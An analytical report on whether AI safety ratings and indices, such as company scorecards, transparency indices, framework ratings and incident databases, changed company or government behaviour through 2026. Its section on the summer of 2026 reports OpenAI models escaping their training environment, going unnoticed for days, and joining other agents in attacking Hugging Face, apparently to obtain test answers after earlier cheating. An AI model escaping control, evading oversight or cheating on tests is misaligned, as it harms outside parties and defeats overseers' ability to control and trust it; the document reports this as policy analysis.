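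The average of these seven scores rose from 1.40 to 1.64 and then fell to 1.47. These changes are not reliable evidence that companies became safer and then more dangerous, because the method changed each time. The number of indicators went from 33 to 35 to 37. The panel went from six reviewers to eight to seven, and only four of the original six were still on it in July 2026. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores for a constant panel.

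If reviewers' grades for the same company typically differ from the average by 0.7 points (a figure invented for illustration), the average of seven reviewers has a standard error of 0.7/√7, or about 0.26. Anthropic's scores differ by at most 0.03, far less than that error. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C was also a change of only 0.03, which crossed the boundary between the two grades at 2.3. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points and then lost 0.55, but it still had no published safety framework at the end, so a change in the panel or the indicators is a likelier explanation than a change at DeepSeek. xAI's fall of 0.52 is probably at least partly real, since the reviewers found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

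### Did the grades change the companies?

In July 2025 the Institute listed changes that each company could make with modest effort. It asked Z.ai to publish the safety framework the company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and asked DeepSeek to publish one too. A year later it was still asking both companies for a framework. The Institute had also asked xAI and Meta to do more risk assessment. In 2026 it found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, but Meta had made more progress and published a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks.

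Meta may have been responding to the grades, but the only evidence is the timing. The Future of Life Institute, which gave the grades, says that Meta and four other companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. A company facing such a deadline would have written a framework even without the grades.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause unilaterally if their AI approached certain danger limits, the commitment the reviewers cared about most. By mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped these pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios made the retreat its headline in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the Index did draw attention to it.

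After the retreat, however, Anthropic's overall score in the Index fell by only 0.01, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, even though the Institute's first recommendation to the company was to restore the pledge. The reviewers may have had good reasons for the higher grade, since the framework had become more detailed and now included a promise of outside audits. But the Index puts pressure on a company to keep an important promise only if breaking it lowers the company's grade. An average of 37 indicators can hide the one that matters most, as the United States' overall rank in the Global Health Security Index did before Covid-19.

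Companies can also ignore the Institute's survey. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies had answered it for the December 2025 edition. For the next edition, the four lowest-ranked companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not reply, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Not replying probably lowered their scores, because reviewers had less to credit, and in July 2025 answering the survey was itself one of the indicators. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit a developer of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The AFP story mistakenly swapped the rankings of DeepSeek, which came eighth, and Z.ai, which came fifth.

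The AI companies with the worst grades seem to care least about them, unlike the governments with the worst trafficking grades. Nobody is known to have withheld money or chips from an AI company because it got an F. The most plausible source of pressure is the companies' own staff, who are hard to replace and often worry about the technology, but no study has tested whether the grades affect who joins or leaves.

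The Index may have more influence through the people who produce it. One member of the panel, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation and backed a California law on AI safety passed in 2025. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, uses the low grades to argue that only binding standards will work. If a campaigner brings the scorecard to a meeting with a legislator who then votes for a bill, the grades may have helped a little, but no one could measure how much.

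### What companies disclosed when someone asked

The best evidence that an AI indicator has changed the behaviour of the companies it measures comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. They score developers of large AI models on whether they disclose each of 100 items, such as the sources of their training data and the amount of computing power they used. Companies in the first edition averaged 37 out of 100.

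For the second edition, in May 2024, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who run the Index, asked companies to submit the information themselves, and the average score rose to 58. They reported that companies had disclosed information on an average of 16.6 items that had not been public before. Companies therefore published this information because the researchers asked for it and were going to publish a score. This evidence comes from the companies' own submissions and does not depend on the timing of the disclosures.

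The average score fell 18 points to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The true decline was probably smaller, because the researchers had added new items on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and had graded xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. They also noticed that the largest American developers ranked in the middle, and suggested that a middling score spares a company embarrassment and leaves it little reason to aim higher.

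In December 2023, two months after the first edition of the Index, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have required similar disclosures but did not pass. Given the bill's name and timing, its sponsors probably knew of the Index, but many people were calling for transparency that year. Disclosure alone also does not make a product safer, as the figures on toxic chemicals showed.

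### Rating promises that the law now relies on

After the Seoul summit, twelve companies published documents that set out how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates risk management, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

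The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if its framework copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. To see how this works, suppose one company scores 60 percent on audits and 10 percent on danger thresholds, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 35 percent, but a company that copied the better practice in each area would score 60. This kind of public rating is useful because it can show that a rival has already promised a measure that a company calls impractical.

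The weakest parts of the frameworks were those that would let an outsider hold a company to its commitments. No company scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most kept the right to decide for themselves when to pause. Some had weakened earlier commitments without explaining why. The researchers scored only what companies had written, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

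Two laws make these documents matter more than most voluntary promises. Under the EU's AI Act, companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The rating was written after both laws and describes them, so it did not bring about either one.

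SB-53 may discourage companies from improving their SaferAI ratings, because more precise commitments score better but carry more legal risk. A company that promises to pause at a precisely defined threshold can be fined for failing to do so, but it is hard to show that a company that "may consider" pausing has broken its commitment. Regulators could remove this incentive to be vague by setting a minimum level of detail, starting from the SaferAI criteria. It is too early to know whether any regulator has used the criteria this way.

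### Incident counts and the speed of progress

Databases of AI incidents record harms such as deepfake fraud and crashes of self-driving cars. The AI Incident Database had 1,200 incidents by October 2025, drawn from about 5,300 reports, many of them news stories. The OECD, which advises mostly rich governments, runs another. People often treat a rising count as a rising danger, but the count is the product of three things:

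reported incidents = harms per use × number of uses × share of harms that get reported

Suppose an AI product causes 2 harms per million uses, people use it 100 million times in a year, and the press reports a tenth of the harms. A database of press-reported incidents gains 20 entries. The next year the product causes 1 harm per million uses, but people use it 300 million times and the press reports a fifth of the harms. The database gains 60 entries, three times as many as the year before, even though each use is half as dangerous.

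Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct for this. For self-driving cars, they could use the miles driven in California, where the law makes companies report every collision. They had no such figure for deepfakes, so they estimated use from the number of "stars" that programmers had given to eight software projects, which is a very indirect measure of the number of fakes. They concluded that statistics alone could not establish how dangerous something was, and proposed that expert panels use the data to assign each type of harm to one of six phases, such as "rare" or "rapid expansion", as health agencies do in an epidemic.

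Their paper also describes how a loosely worded statement spread. The AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale, which it attributed to a "study". The database reached a large audience, but the claim readers saw was stronger than the data could support.

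METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their capabilities rather than harm. Its best-known measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. In 2025 METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it more than triples in a year. If it doubled twice as fast, it would grow almost elevenfold in a year. Changes in the estimated pace therefore greatly affect how much time governments think they have.

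In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for progress accelerated by AI, a condition similar to a trigger. It said it based the decision on expected progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic already had the data, so it cannot have learned much from METR's figure. It may have wanted to act before others asked why it had not, but the only evidence for this is the timing. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

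Government advisers use both kinds of measurement. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes one OECD paper that builds scenarios from how long AI systems can keep working on a task, and another that treats media reports of incidents as an early warning. These papers are better evidence of reach than a newspaper headline, but the OECD advises governments and does not make their decisions.

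### Scores for countries

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scored 135 countries on how well they protect people from harmful uses of AI. The average was about 35 out of 100. Almost all of the governments, 126, had made some commitment, but the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of the cases where a policy was in force. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body. The researchers also deducted points from governments that used AI in unacceptable ways. Doing Business had rewarded changes made only on paper, which the index avoided by scoring implementation as well as laws.

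Countries have gained enforceable protections since the Index's first edition in 2024, but the EU's AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, and the European Commission proposed that law in 2021, before the Index existed. Some of the remaining third could be a response to being scored, though nobody has compared countries that were in the first edition with countries that were not. The Index has at least reached officials. The Canadian and British governments helped pay for it, and the chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme wrote a foreword.

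*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries were to manage advanced AI. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report warns against reading its results as a ranking. Avoiding a ranking gives up the rivalry that made other country ratings effective, but it may make governments more willing to cooperate. AidData's survey suggested that officials give more weight to assessments they have taken part in. The World Internet Conference's report came out in November 2026, too recently to have had any effect.

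AI indicators are also less independent than their number suggests. Yi Zeng, who co-led the World Internet Conference assessment, sits on the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute. Two of the SaferAI researchers who rated the companies' frameworks also contributed to the World Internet Conference assessment. The ratings may all be right, but a legislator who sees three bad ones has heard from fewer than three separate groups of experts.

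### What the public thinks

In a poll published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said it was too fast. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. It also cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

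None of these results shows that an indicator moved opinion. People can form a view of AI from a chatbot, a layoff or a film without having heard of a safety index. To find an effect, pollsters would need to ask people the same question shortly before and after a new edition of an index, or show the scorecard to a random half of respondents. A before-and-after comparison could not have isolated the effect of the Future of Life Institute's grades in July 2026, because news of the OpenAI incident broke the same month.

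Public worry about AI is also more widespread than intense. People can think AI is moving too fast and still vote based on prices or immigration, so polls alone may do little to raise S.

### The summer of 2026

A strong rival explanation for the American measures of late 2026 is that politicians were reacting to events. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* traces the growing alarm to July, when it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped from their training environment and joined many other AI agents in attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Nobody noticed for days, until Hugging Face raised the alarm. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026), an article by Taiwan's former digital minister, says the models were trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI later admitted that its models had cheated before, but those cases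 had harmed no outside company and drawn no attention.

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called on the US government to support international cooperation on the pace of AI development. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. His post got 153 million views in 36 hours. Time's cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), credited the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep outside evaluators permanently on site, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise.

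On 29 September AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. By December, according to Reuters, six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Members of Congress had also made three major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

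The timing suggests that incidents have influenced policy more than indicators have. By the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute had published three editions of its AI Safety Index, with many D and F grades, yet the federal government had revoked earlier safety orders and tried to stop states from regulating AI. The White House reached its accord about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reported that the president floated further controls after the incident. Nobody has found him or the bills' sponsors citing a grade or a clock setting as a reason.

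The incident's effect is harder to separate from that of insiders' warnings. Coxon and Amodei spoke within days of each other, after a summer of bad news, and each may have influenced the White House. Britain's cybersecurity agency reported a marked rise in attacks using AI from September. The rise came too late to explain much of the accord, but it could have helped the bills.

New capabilities affected policy even before the incident. In April Anthropic released a model called Mythos to only a few organisations, because it was so good at finding security flaws. On 12 June the US government blocked the company from releasing it to foreigners, and on 30 June it lifted the ban. Officials made this policy change quickly, out of concern about what a particular model could do and without a recommendation from any published rating.

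Ratings of AI companies may still have influenced what politicians asked for. The Institute had criticized companies in July for lacking independent audits, and SaferAI had scored companies on audits the year before. In Kingdon's terms, both groups had a solution ready when the events opened a policy window. But audits are a standard remedy in finance and aviation, so a White House official could have thought of them without reading any index.

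### Stories and statistics for legislators

Few studies have tested how legislators respond to information about AI. The closest is Schiff and Schiff's (2023) field experiment, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy and varied whether the message contained a story or expert information. Stories engaged legislators at least as well as expert information did, even though the subject was technical.

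This fits what happened in 2026, when a story about agents that cheated on a test and attacked a company got further than four editions of a report card. But Schiff and Schiff measured whether legislators engaged with a message, not how they voted, and they did not test a rating. The publisher of an AI index could test one with its next edition at little cost. It could send a random half of the country's state legislators the companies' grades and the other half an account of an incident at one of the companies, then count how many in each group sponsored or backed an AI bill in the following session.
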